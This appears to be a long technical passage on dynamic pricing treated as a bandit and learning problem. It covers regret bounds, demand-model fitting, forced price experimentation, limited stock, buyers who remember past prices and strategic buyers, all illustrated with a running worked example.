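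Suppose demand in the running example might fall by 8 percentage points per dollar instead of 7.5, with 41.25% of visitors still buying at $7.50. The best price would then be about $7.33. Both demand lines give the same sales at $7.50, so the seller must try another price to tell them apart. At $6.50 the shares of visitors who buy differ by half a percentage point, and the test needs about 40,000 visitors, at a cost of 7.5 cents each if the original line is true. At $5.50 the shares differ by a full point, so about 10,000 visitors are enough, but the cost rises to 30 cents each. Either test costs about $3,000. If the steeper line is true, switching to its best price would earn the seller only about a quarter of a cent more per visitor, so the test pays only if more than a million visitors are still to come.

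### Identical, random and adversarial buyers

Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) derived limits on the cost of learning for three kinds of buyers. Learning costs the least when every buyer has the same valuation. Suppose prices can go up to $100 and every buyer's valuation is $70, but the seller knows only that it is between $50 and $100. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) describes Kleinberg and Leighton's pricing rule, which starts with a step of one quarter of the range.

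The seller asks $75 and the first visitor refuses. The seller then squares the step to one sixteenth, or $6.25, and sells at $56.25, $62.50 and $68.75. It squares the step again to 1/256, or about 39 cents, and sells at $69.14, $69.53 and $69.92 before a visitor refuses $70.31. After eight visitors, it knows the valuation to within 39 cents. It has lost $140 from the two refusals and about $24 from underpricing the six sales.

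The rule climbs in small steps because a refusal loses the whole sale, while a price slightly too low loses only the difference. Each step size leads to at most one refusal, which loses at most $100, and all the sales at that step size together lose at most another $100. The fourth step size is 1/65,536 of the range and the fifth is about one four-billionth, so the seller needs very few step sizes. Regret grows as log log T, and no rule can make it grow more slowly. This result depends on every visitor having the same valuation and buying whenever the price is no higher than that valuation.

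When valuations are independent draws from one distribution, how fast regret grows with T depends on the shape of the revenue curve. According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, Kleinberg and Leighton's √(T log T) applies if revenue has a single highest point, away from the ends of the price range, and is twice differentiable with a negative second derivative there. Without those assumptions, regret can be as high as T^(2/3). This reconciles published summaries that appear to disagree. Rawat gives the minimax regret as √T and *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* gives √(T log T), neither mentioning a smoothness condition, while Dai and colleagues give T^(2/3). Even when revenue meets the conditions, the constant in front of √T depends on the demand distribution, as *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011) notes.

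If the revenue curve has curvature but isn't smooth, the rate lies between the two. Curvature here means that revenue falls at least in proportion to the square of the distance from the best price. The curve can still come to a sharp point or drop suddenly just above the best price. Few prices earn close to the maximum revenue, which makes learning easier, but the seller needs a fine grid of prices to avoid missing the peak. With about T^(2/5) prices, the loss from trying worse prices and the loss from missing the peak are both about T^(3/5). Dai and colleagues prove that no posted-price rule can achieve a better rate for this class of curves.

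In the third case, an adversary chooses the valuations without knowing the seller's random choices, according to IEEE Computer Society. If the seller runs Exp3 on a grid of prices, the regret against the best fixed price is about T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3), and no rule can do better than T^(2/3). The exponent is the same for random buyers with unrestricted demand, so independent buyers lower it only if the seller can also assume something about the shape of demand.

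### What it costs to see only purchases

These limits depend partly on noise in buyers' decisions and partly on bandit feedback. Dai and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing learning from posted prices to learning from full feedback, which reveals each buyer's valuation. Buyers are independent, and the table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about demand | Posted prices | Full feedback |
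|---|---|---|
| None | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Regular | √T | √T |
| Curved at the peak | T^(3/5) | T^(1/3) |
| Monotone hazard rate | √T | T^(1/3) |

The hazard rate is the rate at which remaining buyers drop out as the price rises. On the straight line, it is 16.7% per dollar at $7, because a $1 increase would lose 7.5 of every 45 buyers, and 25% per dollar at $9. The hazard rate is monotone if it never falls as the price rises. This condition holds for uniform, normal and exponential valuations, but can fail if most visitors want a bargain and a few would pay almost anything. Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires each extra sale the seller gains by lowering its price to add no more revenue than the one before.

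Under full feedback, the seller sees each visitor's valuation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a seller learning from a million visitors with unrestricted demand loses about as much as the largest possible revenue from 10,000 visitors under posted prices, and from 1,000 under full feedback. With a monotone hazard rate, the figures are 1,000 and 100 visitors. For regular demand, seeing valuations does not improve the exponent on the number of visitors.

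A menu of two options gives the seller nearly all the benefit of full feedback in every row. To compare $7 with $7.50, the seller can use a menu like the earlier one for $7 and $9, charging $6.86 for a 98% chance of getting the product or $7.01 for getting it with certainty. A visitor's choice shows whether the valuation is below $7, between $7 and $7.50, or at least $7.50.

These answers show how a change from $7 to $7.50 would affect profit from each visitor.

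| Valuation | Share of visitors | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below $7 | 55% | None |
| $7 to $7.49 | 3.75% | −$5.00 |
| $7.50 or more | 41.25% | +$0.50 |

The average change is the 1.9 cents between the two prices. Because few visitors are in the middle row, the change varies much less from visitor to visitor than profit does. The seller therefore needs about 11,800 visitors in total to detect the 1.9-cent difference at two standard errors, compared with about 308,000 if it posts each price separately. The test costs about $220 instead of $2,900.

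This advantage is general, because when two prices are close together and earn almost the same, few buyers can have values between them, or the higher price would lose too many sales. If demand is curved at its peak or has a monotone hazard rate, all prices within e of the best profit lie within about √e of each other. The seller can then compare them with about √e/e² visitors instead of 1/e². If each visitor costs the seller e in lost profit, the comparison costs about 1/√e. Setting this equal to e × T, the cost of ignoring the difference, gives regret of about T^(1/3).

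Dai and colleagues' rule repeatedly halves the difference it tries to detect, drops prices that perform too poorly and adds new ones between those that remain. One end of every interval it tests is already known to be nearly the best price, so the seller can give that price almost all the weight in the menu and lose little revenue. When buyers are adversarial, Dai and colleagues use a third option for the price the seller wants to exploit, which lowers regret from T^(2/3) to about √T. It is not known whether two options would be enough.

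The logarithmic factors matter for a real shop. For unrestricted demand, the proven bound on the two-option rule is proportional to √T × (log T)⁴, where the logarithm is natural. At a million visitors, (log T)⁴ is more than 36,000, so with a constant of one the bound would exceed all the revenue the seller could earn. It would become useful only after about 200 billion visitors. The rule may do far better than its bound, as the comparison of $7 and $7.50 suggests, but the theorem does not guarantee a saving for a shop of ordinary size.

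## What a seller gains by assuming a shape for demand

Two-option menus help because the seller learns more from each visitor's answer. A seller with ordinary posted prices can also learn more from each answer if it assumes that demand at one price is related to demand at another. The rules for separate arms don't use this assumption.

Demand in the running example is a straight line, so the share of visitors who buy at $7, halfway between $5 and $9, is the average of the shares at those two prices. If 100 visitors see $5 and another 100 see $9, the average of the two measured shares estimates demand at $7 with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The seller would have to show $7 to about 220 visitors to estimate demand there as precisely.

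Fitting a line also reduces the effect of bad luck. In the ten-visitor test with six, four and four sales, measured profit per visitor was 80 cents higher at $9 than at $7. With the line that best fits those sales, 0.817 − 0.05p, the difference is 23 cents. The wrong price, $9, still appears more profitable, but it would take fewer additional visitors to correct the error.

The line also ranks prices that the seller has never tried. If equal numbers of visitors see $5 and $9, and shares s₅ and s₉ of them buy, the best price on the line through those two points is, in dollars,

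4.50 + (s₅ + s₉) ÷ (s₅ − s₉)

With the true shares of 60% and 30%, the formula gives $7.50. Suppose a seller with 10,000 visitors tests $5 and $9 on 250 visitors each and then charges the price from the formula. Its expected regret, compared with always charging $7.50, is about $320. The best explore-then-commit test of $5, $7 and $9 has a regret of about $730 by the same standard.

### Fitting the line and keeping prices spread out

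A seller that commits after one test never corrects its estimated demand line. The main alternative to a plain bandit is to refit a demand model after every sale and charge the model's best price, while deliberately varying the price enough to keep improving the estimates. Keskin and Zeevi work out how much variation that takes. Their motivating example is a bank that can quote each loan applicant a different interest rate but often keeps one rate for a long time.

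In their model, demand in period t is

D_t = α + βp_t + ε_t

where α and β are unknown numbers and ε_t is random noise with an average of zero. They measure prices from the unit cost upward, so the best price is −α/(2β). In the running example, α is 0.825 and β is −0.075, which gives $5.50 above the $2 cost, or $7.50.

Least squares estimates the slope from past prices p_s and sales D_s as

β̂ = Σ(p_s − p̄)(D_s − D̄) ÷ Σ(p_s − p̄)²

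where p̄ and D̄ are the averages so far. A sale counts for more if its price was far from the average price, and if every price was the same, the formula divides zero by zero. The sum in the denominator, the total squared spread of past prices, is the same sum that determines the standard error of the slope. Keskin and Zeevi use it as their measure of information, and prove that the probability of an estimation error above any given size falls exponentially as the sum grows.

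But spread costs money, because lost profit grows with the square of a price's distance from $7.50. Regret is therefore proportional to X, the sum of these squared distances. X also limits what the seller can know about the best price, because sales at $7.50 alone don't reveal the slope. Keskin and Zeevi prove that in the worst case, leaving out constants, the next price has an expected squared error of at least about 1/X. X then grows by at least about 1/X each period, so X² grows by at least about 2. After T periods X is at least about √(2T), so regret must grow at least as fast as √T.

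They also prove that a seller can come within a logarithmic factor of this limit if it meets two conditions. The squared spread of its prices must grow at least in proportion to √t, and the sum of squared distances between its prices and the greedy prices must grow no faster than √t. Greedy pricing violates the first condition, and testing prices on a fixed share of visitors, as epsilon-greedy does with a constant ε, violates the second.

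Simulations suggest that √t is the right target in practice too. Keskin and Zeevi used a demand line of 1.1 − 0.5p and made the spread grow at four rates. Regret grew most slowly, as √T, when the spread grew as √t. When the spread grew faster, as t^(3/4), regret grew as T^0.70. When the spread grew more slowly, regret grew as T^0.64 for t^(1/4) and as T^0.80 for log t.

### Two ways to force the spread

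Keskin and Zeevi describe a rule by Broder and Rusmevichientong (2012) that divides selling into longer and longer cycles. The seller starts each cycle by charging fixed test prices, then charges the price that looks best under the fitted model. Suppose each cycle begins with one visitor at $5 and one at $9, followed by one visitor at the fitted price in the first cycle, two in the second and so on. The first 10,000 visitors fill about 139 cycles, and the tests cost about $89. A million visitors fill about 1,412 cycles, and the tests cost about $900, roughly ten times as much for a hundred times as many visitors.

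Den Boer and Zwart (2013) instead control the variance of the prices. Whenever the greedy price is too close to the average of past prices, the seller moves it farther away. In Keskin and Zeevi's version, the minimum distance in period t is κt^(−1/4), where κ is a constant that the seller chooses. With κ at $3.50, the minimum distance is $1.11 for the hundredth visitor, 35 cents for the ten-thousandth, and 11 cents for the millionth. If the greedy price were already right, these moves would cost at most about $180 over 10,000 visitors and $1,840 over a million.

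The two rules achieve the same growth rate, but under the first a few visitors see a price far from the usual one, while under the second almost everyone sees a price slightly off the best estimate. The second rule suits a seller that doesn't want customers to find out that one paid $5 and the next $9.

Both rules require the seller to keep changing the price, which some sellers can't do. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* allows only a fixed number of price changes, but assumes that demand is one of a finite list of known curves. A seller launching a product may also want an accurate estimate of demand's slope for its own sake. In *Pricing Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang study how that aim conflicts with earning revenue during the test and with avoiding a rare but very large loss.

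With several products, the direction of the price changes matters as well as their size. If a shop always raises and lowers the prices of its basic and premium versions together, it can't tell how much each price affects the sales of each version. Keskin and Zeevi therefore have the seller move its prices in as many independent directions as it has products. The √T limit is the same as for one product.

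### The value of knowing demand at one price

A seller that has charged the same price for years knows how much it sells at that price. Keskin and Zeevi call this the incumbent price and show that knowing demand at that price lowers the limit on regret from √T to log T.

Suppose the shop in the running example has long charged $9 and knows that 30% of visitors buy. Only the slope of the line is unknown, and charging any other price helps measure it. Each visitor at $7.50 adds 2.25, the square of $1.50, to the sum of squared distances from $9. The seller can therefore charge the best price every time and still learn the slope to within about a third of a percentage point per dollar after 10,000 visitors.

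Information now grows in proportion to the number of visitors, so the squared error of the price after t visitors is about 1/t. Adding these errors over T visitors gives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T, which is about log T, and regret grows at the same rate.

The seller still needs to vary the price deliberately, because greedy pricing can get stuck at the incumbent price. In a simulation of a million periods, with an incumbent price of 1.00 and a best price of 1.10, regret grew linearly under greedy pricing and logarithmically under the controlled rule. The theorem also excludes the case where the incumbent price is exactly the best price, since the seller would then have to stop learning to price correctly.

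No seller knows its demand exactly, even at a price it has charged for years. If 10,000 past visitors saw $9, the share who buy at that price has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. When the seller estimates the slope by comparing $9 with $7.50, this adds an error of about 0.31 points per dollar, which more sales at $7.50 can't remove. Keskin and Zeevi treat the uncertainty about demand at the established price as negligible next to the uncertainty about the slope. That is reasonable for a bank with years of data on one interest rate, but less so for a shop that changed its price last spring.

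### Adding demand theory to a bandit

A seller can also add economic assumptions to a bandit algorithm. *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments* (Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy, 2019) assumes only that demand never rises with price, and combines that assumption with data on customer segments, which are groups of customers who share observable characteristics and have similar valuations.

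Suppose the running example's visitors are 40% students, 30% families and 30% businesses. The seller's tests indicate that no student will pay $5, that every family will pay $5 but none will pay $9, and that every business will pay $9. Demand is then 60% at $5 and 30% at $9. At $7 the businesses will buy and the students won't, but the families might or might not, so demand is between 30% and 60%.

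| Price | Lowest possible profit per visitor | Highest possible profit per visitor |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| $7 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| $9 | $2.10 | $2.10 |

The seller can drop $5, because the highest possible profit at $5 is below the lowest possible profit at $9. The seller keeps $7, which might earn more than either.

For the remaining prices, the seller uses a UCB index with a smaller bonus. *UCB with Partial Identification (PI)* (Fan, 2023) gives formulas for two versions. In the simpler one, the bonus is proportional to the price, or to the margin if the product has a unit cost, because a sale at a low price can't earn as much as one at a high price. After 100 visitors at each of the example's three prices, the bonuses would be $1.01 at $5, $1.69 at $7 and $2.36 at $9, whereas UCB1 adds $2.36 to all three. The tuned version also multiplies the bonus by an estimate of the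 remaining uncertainty. If that estimate were 0.1, the bonuses would be at most 7, 12 and 17 cents, small enough for differences in profit to affect the choice.

Misra and colleagues prove that their method is asymptotically optimal for any demand curve that never rises with price. They compare it in simulations with balanced experiments, in which every price is shown equally often, and with standard dynamic pricing methods from computer science. In a simulation calibrated on a field experiment, their method earns 43% more profit than a balanced experiment during the month of testing and 4% more over a year. The yearly gain is smaller because a seller that runs a balanced experiment stops testing after a month and then charges the price that did best.

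According to Rawat, the firm was ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service, with 7,870 customers a month in 1,000 segments and ten prices from $19 to $399. Rawat puts the method's profit at 98% of what a seller that knew demand would earn, and describes the work as a field deployment, although the paper's abstract calls it a simulation. On average, each segment has fewer than eight customers a month, and fewer than one at each price. The method therefore depends heavily on customers in the same segment having similar valuations.

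The field data probably come from a large randomized price experiment that Dubé and Misra (2017) describe in *Scalable Price Targeting*. In the published version, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022), they find that the best single price would earn the firm 55% more profit than the price it had been charging. If the data do come from that experiment, the firm stood to gain far more from running any competent price test than from choosing a bandit over a balanced test.

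Few sellers have such detailed segments. *Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve* presents a method that needs only each price charged and whether the visitor bought. The method represents the seller's beliefs as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over demand curves in which demand at nearby prices tends to be similar. To choose a price, the seller draws one curve at random from this distribution and charges the best price for that curve, as in Thompson sampling. A second version draws only curves in which demand falls as the price rises.

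In the paper's simulations, buyers' valuations followed one of three distributions, and the seller could change its price after every ten buyers. The table gives cumulative profit as a percentage of the most any price could have earned, averaged over the three distributions.

| Buyers | Prices available | Separate prices | Similar demand at nearby prices | Similar and falling demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
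| 500 | 5 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| 500 | 100 | 37.8% | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 91.7% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 62.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% |

Assuming that nearby prices perform similarly lowered profit slightly when the seller had five widely spaced prices, but more than doubled profit over the first 500 buyers when it had 100. A seller that treats prices as separate arms does better with a short list, while one that assumes demand falls as price rises can use a long list and get closer to the true best price.

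Assuming that demand falls as price rises helped mainly when the best price was near the bottom of the range. Profit from a single visitor varies more at high prices, so a seller who doesn't make that assumption has to test high prices many times before ruling them out. When most buyers had high valuations, the assumption raised profit by about 1% or less.

### Products and buyers with observable features

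A shop that sells used laptops may never stock the same one twice, so it can't test several prices on each, but it can describe each laptop by features such as memory and age. Xu and Wang assume that a buyer's valuation is a weighted sum of these features plus a random deviation that varies from buyer to buyer. The seller doesn't know the weights but does know the exact distribution of the deviations.

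Because the seller knows the distribution of the deviations, sales at any price are informative. Suppose the deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50, and 16% of buyers accept $300 for a certain kind of laptop. Then $300 is about one standard deviation above the average valuation, so the average is about $250. The seller could have learned this average from sales at $200 or $250 too, so it has no uninformative price to avoid.

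As with an incumbent price, the seller can learn while always charging the price that looks best. Xu and Wang's first rule divides sales into rounds that double in length. After each round, the seller finds the weights that make the observed sales and refusals most likely, and uses them to set prices in the next round. If the products are independent draws from some population, regret grows in proportion to d × log T, where d is the number of features. A second rule updates the weights after every offer and achieves the same rate even if an opponent chooses the order of the products. The best earlier result for that case, with a constant level of noise, was regret that grew as T^(2/3).

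The guarantee no longer holds if the deviations are normal but the seller doesn't know their standard deviation. Xu and Wang prove that regret must then grow at least as fast as √T, even if the seller knows all the weights and every product is identical. Suppose valuations average $250 and the laptop costs the seller nothing. Half of all buyers accept $250 whatever the standard deviation is, so sales at that price don't help the seller estimate it. The best price is $250 if the standard deviation is about $200, but a seller that charges only $250 can't confirm this. Xu and Wang suggest estimating the standard deviation from past sales, but don't prove that this keeps regret low.

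According to *Semi-Parametric Dynamic Contextual Pricing* (2019), a seller can learn the weights and the whole distribution together with regret of about √T. Regret may therefore grow little faster when the seller doesn't know the distribution at all than when only its standard deviation is unknown.

Buyers may also differ in the weights they put on a product's features. Some laptop buyers care mostly about memory and others about how light the laptop is. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) explains that the seller can't run a separate learning rule for each type of buyer, because it doesn't see which type has refused an offer and so doesn't know whose weights to revise. The type that matters most for the price can also change from one product to the next.

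### When the assumed shape is wrong

A seller that assumes the wrong shape for demand can end up charging the wrong price. Suppose demand halves with every $4 increase in price, so that 60% of visitors buy at $5, 30% at $9 and 15% at $13. The best price is then $7.77. A seller that tests $5 and $13 and draws a straight line between the results will charge $8.83. It will lose about 3 cents per visitor however many people it tests, because more data improve its estimate of the line but don't correct the assumption that demand follows a straight line.

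Besbes and Zeevi (2012) argue in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* that a straight-line model of demand can still lead to the best price if the seller keeps refitting it near the current price. In each stage, the seller charges its current price and a slightly different one for the same number of periods, and fits a line to that stage's sales alone. It then moves to the best price according to that line. With each stage, the difference between the two prices shrinks and the stages get longer.

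With two prices close together, the line has nearly the same height and slope as the true demand curve at that point. If D is the share who buy at the current price p, and b is how fast that share falls per dollar, the next price is

½ × (p + c + D/b)

where c is the unit cost. In the example, a seller that starts at $5 moves to $6.39, $7.08, $7.42 and $7.60, if chance variation in sales is ignored. Each step halves the distance to $7.77.

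The price stops changing only when p − c equals D/b, which is where the slope of true profit is zero. The fitted line is accurate at that price, though it is wrong at others. When fitted at $7.77, it predicts that 55% of visitors would buy at $5 and 3.5% at $13, while the true figures are 60% and 15%. The seller doesn't need those predictions. The greedy seller stuck at $9 had a line with the right height but the wrong slope, and testing a second price prevents that error.

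Besbes and Zeevi prove that, with suitable stage lengths, regret grows no faster than (log T)² × √T. Apart from the logarithms, this is the best that a seller can guarantee even if it knows that demand is a straight line. They also simulated a similar rule that uses all past data, with 500 random demand curves of each of three shapes. At a moderate noise level and test size, the rule earned 95% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods when demand was straight or S-shaped, and 96% when it was exponential. With twice the noise and half the test size, it earned only 80% when demand was S-shaped.

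The proof requires demand to be stable and smooth, and revenue to have a single peak inside the allowed price range. Demand also can't curve too sharply. If D′ is the slope of the demand curve and D″ the rate at which the slope changes, the condition is

½ × D × |D″| ÷ (D′)² < 1

at every allowed price. This ratio is roughly the factor by which each refit multiplies the distance to the best price. It is zero for a straight line, which needs only one step, and one half for the exponential curve. For an S-shaped logit curve, the condition holds if fewer than three quarters of visitors buy at every allowed price. A sudden drop in sales at $10 would violate the smoothness assumption, and the theorem covers only a monopolist, so it doesn't deal with models that are wrong because they leave out rivals.

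The seller must also estimate both the line's height at a price of zero and its slope. Besbes and Zeevi consider a seller that fixes the height and estimates only the slope. Its price can settle at the wrong level or swing back and forth indefinitely, and the seller may mistake the swings for changes in demand.

A seller that relies on an incumbent price takes a similar risk. Suppose it knows that 60% of visitors buy at $5, and demand is the exponential curve above. If it fits a straight line through that point and its sales at the current price, it will settle at about $6.88 instead of $7.77 and lose nearly 3 cents per visitor. Although knowing one point lowers regret to log T when demand is a straight line, relying on it this way causes a lasting error when demand is curved.

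*Guarantees in Price Experimentation* (Malladi, 2025) offers a cautious rule for a seller that knows little about the shape of its demand. Each period, the seller sets its price as if demand were a straight line through its last price and quantity, with sales falling at the fastest conceivable rate as the price rises. Malladi proves that this rule maximizes guaranteed profit, and that prices and profits rise together.

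That guarantee can cost the seller profit. Suppose the seller in the running example knows only that demand falls by at most 15 percentage points per dollar, twice the true rate. If it starts at $5 and observes demand exactly, it raises its price to $5.50 and then to about $5.63, but never goes above $5.67. Even at $5.67, it would earn about $2.02 per visitor, 25 cents less than at $7.50.

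## The argument that automated pricing is a bandit problem

A straight demand line can be the wrong assumption, and so can the bandit model itself. Bichler and colleagues argue that the model is especially relevant to automated pricing. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. The seller sees only what its own price earned.
2. It doesn't know the demand curve.
3. Today's price doesn't change what prices will earn tomorrow.
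4. The best fixed price is a fair yardstick for the seller's results.
5. Trying a price is cheap.

The strongest form of the argument starts with a new seller on a large platform. The seller can't calculate the best price because it knows neither the demand curve nor its rivals' costs. It can only set a price, see the profit and adjust. A bandit rule needs no other information, and the seller can run one for each of thousands of products. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, add that such rules adjust faster than methods that track more of the market, which matters when conditions keep changing.

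The first two premises describe many marketplace sellers well, but they concern only the seller's information. A seller can have bandit feedback and still need more than a bandit rule, for example when each sale leaves less stock for later buyers. Whether pricing is a bandit problem therefore depends mainly on the other three premises.

### When stock is limited

Suppose the seller in the running example has 300 units, expects 1,000 visitors, and can return unsold units for the $2 they cost. Ignoring chance variation, its total profit at each price would be as follows.

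| Price | Profit per visitor while stock lasts | Units visitors would buy | Total profit from 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.80 | 600 | $900 |
| $7 | $2.25 | 450 | $1,500 |
| $9 | $2.10 | 300 | $2,100 |

A seller following an ordinary bandit rule would learn that $7 earns the most per visitor, settle on it, and sell out after about 667 visitors. It would have made $600 more at $9. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* corrects this by changing what the seller estimates. Each price still gets an index, as in UCB, but the index is now an optimistic estimate of the total profit from charging that price until either the stock or the visitors run out. For k units and n visitors, that total is roughly

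margin × the smaller of k and n × D(p)

For any demand curve, this rule earns at most about (k log n)^(2/3) less than the best fixed price, and no rule can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor. The loss depends mainly on k, the number of units, since a seller with 300 units can't lose more than 300 sales.

When very little stock is left, a seller can earn more on average by changing the price between visitors than by keeping the best fixed price. With one unit and one visitor to come, the seller should charge $7, which earns $2.25 on average. With two visitors to come, the seller should ask the first for $9 and, if that visitor refuses, the second for $7. This plan earns an average of $2.10 + 0.70 × $2.25, or $3.68, compared with $2.25 + 0.55 × $2.25, or $3.49, for asking both for $7. Both visitors have the same chance of buying at each price, but a sale to the first uses up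 the unit that the second might have bought.

A seller with only a few prices to choose from may also earn more by combining them. With 400 units for 1,000 visitors, $9 earns $2,100 and leaves about 100 units unsold, while $7 earns $2,000 and sells out early. Showing $7 to two thirds of visitors and $9 to the rest sells all 400 units and earns about $2,200. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) uses a model that covers such cases. In a bandit with knapsacks, each choice brings an unknown reward and uses up an unknown amount of a limited resource.

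Their seller wants to reach a target, such as $2.15 per visitor, rather than the highest possible profit. In this example, the seller can reach that target with the stock it has only by using a mixture of prices. The seller runs a learning rule for a while, averages its choices into a candidate mixture, and keeps using that mixture until the data cast doubt on its profit or show that it may use stock too quickly. It also holds back some stock, because a run of early sales could exhaust the supply even if the mixture is right on average. If the target is attainable, the total expected shortfall stays below a fixed amount however long the seller trades. Limited stock changes what the seller must estimate, but it can still use a bandit rule if it knows its stock and roughly how many visitors to expect.

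### When buyers remember past prices

Pricing is harder to treat as a bandit problem when buyers remember past prices. Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017) study buyers who respond to a product's earlier prices as well as its current one in *Learning to Price with Reference Effects*. A Black Friday discount, for example, attracts people partly because the price was higher the week before.

Suppose a shop sets its price each week at either $7 or $9. At $7, 45% of visitors usually buy, but 60% buy in the first week after a cut from $9.

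| Last week's price | Profit per visitor at $7 this week | Profit per visitor at $9 this week |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $2.25 | $2.10 |
| $9 | $3.00 | $2.10 |

In any given week, charging $7 earns more than charging the other price, whatever the shop charged the week before. But alternating between the two prices earns $2.55 per visitor, compared with $2.25 for always charging $7.

A bandit rule would miss this. If the shop tests the prices in random order, half of its $7 weeks follow a $9 week, so it measures an average profit of about $2.63 at $7 and $2.10 at $9. It settles on $7 and then earns $2.25, which is less than the $2.36 it averaged during the test.

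Regret also becomes misleading if the shop calculates it from the profits that each price would have earned in the weeks as they happened. Suppose the shop alternates between $9 and $7. In the $9 weeks, $7 would have earned $2.25 per visitor, and in the $7 weeks it did earn $3.00, so the calculated profit from a constant price of $7 is about $2.63. Compared with always charging $7, the shop appears to have lost 7.5 cents per visitor, but it actually gained 30 cents, because it would not have earned $3.00 in the $7 weeks without the $9 weeks before them. A shop that used Exp3 to reduce this kind of regret would drift towards $7 and away from the better plan.

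Kazerouni and Van Roy consider a coat seller who sets a new price each week of a six-month season. The best plan is a sequence of prices. With three possible prices and 26 weeks, there are about 2.5 trillion sequences, far too many to treat as separate arms. In their method, Thompson Pricing, the seller starts each season by drawing one demand model at random from its beliefs. It calculates the best sequence for that model, follows it all season, and then updates its beliefs. Because the seller plans the whole season at once, it can test effects that take several weeks to appear. Kazerouni and Van Roy prove that regret over K seasons grows at about √K × log K, so the average loss per season shrinks towards zero.

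### From a bandit to reinforcement learning

Stock and remembered prices are both states, meaning things that carry over from one period to the next and change what a price will earn. In reinforcement learning with states, the seller learns a value for each price in each state:

value of a price = expected profit now + value of the best plan from the next state

Suppose the alternating shop has just charged $7 and has two weeks left. Charging $7 again is worth $2.25 + $2.25 = $4.50 per weekly visitor, and charging $9 is worth $2.10 + $3.00 = $5.10. In a bandit problem, the price doesn't affect the next state, so the last term is the same for every price and the seller can ignore it.

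Bichler and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for markets in which demand depends on the day of the week or on a customer's history. But the shop's prices don't affect which day comes next, so it can run one bandit for weekdays and another for weekends. A customer's history does depend on the prices the customer saw, so in that case the shop has to plan ahead.

Modelling a state may not be worthwhile even when one exists. If the cut to $7 attracted fewer than three extra buyers per hundred visitors, instead of 15, always charging $7 would beat alternating, and an ordinary bandit rule would lead the shop to that price.

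Modelling the state also takes much more data. If buyers remember the last n weekly prices and the shop has three prices, it has to learn 3^(n+1) averages. Each average takes 2,930 visitors, the number needed to tell $7 from $9, so the shop needs about 8,800 visitors if buyers remember no past prices, 26,400 if they remember one week and 712,000 if they remember four. Bichler and colleagues make the same objection to Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning whose simplest version stores a separate value for every combination of state and price. They say it needs many rounds of training and adapts slowly when the market changes.

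The shop can reduce the data it needs by assuming a shape for demand. In Kazerouni and Van Roy's straight-line model, each remembered price raises or lowers demand in proportion to its size. The model has 2 + n(n + 1)/2 unknown numbers, or 12 instead of 243 for four weeks of memory. If buyers respond only to price cuts, as in the example, the model is wrong and the shop might again miss the gain from alternating.

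### When buyers refuse in order to pay less later

In the example with valuations of $100 and $52, the seller gained by offering the product to the first buyer at $100, because that buyer's response helped it choose a price for the second. Loginova and Taylor's main model has one buyer who visits twice. On each visit the buyer values the product at either $100 or $52, and only the buyer knows the probability of a high valuation.

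Suppose the seller asks for $60 on the first visit, and will ask for $100 on the second if the buyer accepts and $52 if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a high valuation of $100 gains $40 by accepting, but nothing on the next visit. Refusing gives up the $40 for a chance to gain $48 later. The buyer does better to refuse if the probability of another high valuation is above five sixths, so buyers with the strongest demand hide it by refusing.

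If the seller starts by treating every probability as equally likely, these refusals reduce the chance of a sale at $60 from 50% to about 35%, and the seller can then expect to take about $74 over the two visits. Loginova and Taylor's formulas give about $82 if the seller starts at $100, while charging $52 twice brings in $104. They prove that in the seller's best equilibrium, the seller never charges a first price that would reveal anything about the buyer. In another equilibrium, buyers with low valuations refuse even prices they could accept, to show that their valuations are low. The seller may then start below $52 to prevent this.

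More tests don't solve this problem, because a refusal no longer shows that the buyer's valuation is below the price. The seller would do better if it could commit to not using a buyer's answers to set that buyer's later prices. It could also set each buyer's price using only what it has learned from other buyers. One shopper among thousands has almost no influence on next week's public price, so has little reason to refuse a good offer. The seller loses this protection when it sets personal prices from each customer's own purchases, or when it negotiates repeatedly with one large customer.

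Even a small buyer may gain by waiting if the shop often changes its price. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* rules this out by assuming that each buyer comes once and can't choose when. Suppose instead that 30 of every 100 visitors would pay $9, but 10 of those 30 come back the next day and buy at $7. The shop then measures a profit of $1.40 per visitor at $9 instead of $2.10, and counts the delayed purchases as extra demand at $7.

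### When demand drifts

If demand changes, even the best fixed price can perform poorly. Suppose the share of visitors who buy is 15 percentage points lower than usual at every price for half the year and 15 points higher for the other half. The best price is then $6.50 in the low season and $8.50 in the high season. A seller that charged $7.50 all year would have no regret by the usual measure, but it would earn 7.5 cents less per visitor than one that changed its price with the season. Over 10,000 visitors, the difference is $750, more than twice the $320 that a seller with stable demand lost by testing $5 and $9 and fitting a line.

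*Low-Rank Bandit Methods for High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing* (Mueller, Syrgkanis and Taddy, 2018) proves that a seller with many products can approach the revenue of the best fixed set of prices, even if demand changes in every period to the seller's disadvantage. Like Exp3's guarantee, this one holds for any pattern of change, but a seller in a seasonal market could still lose the $750. Work on changing demand therefore usually compares the seller with someone who knows the best price in every period.

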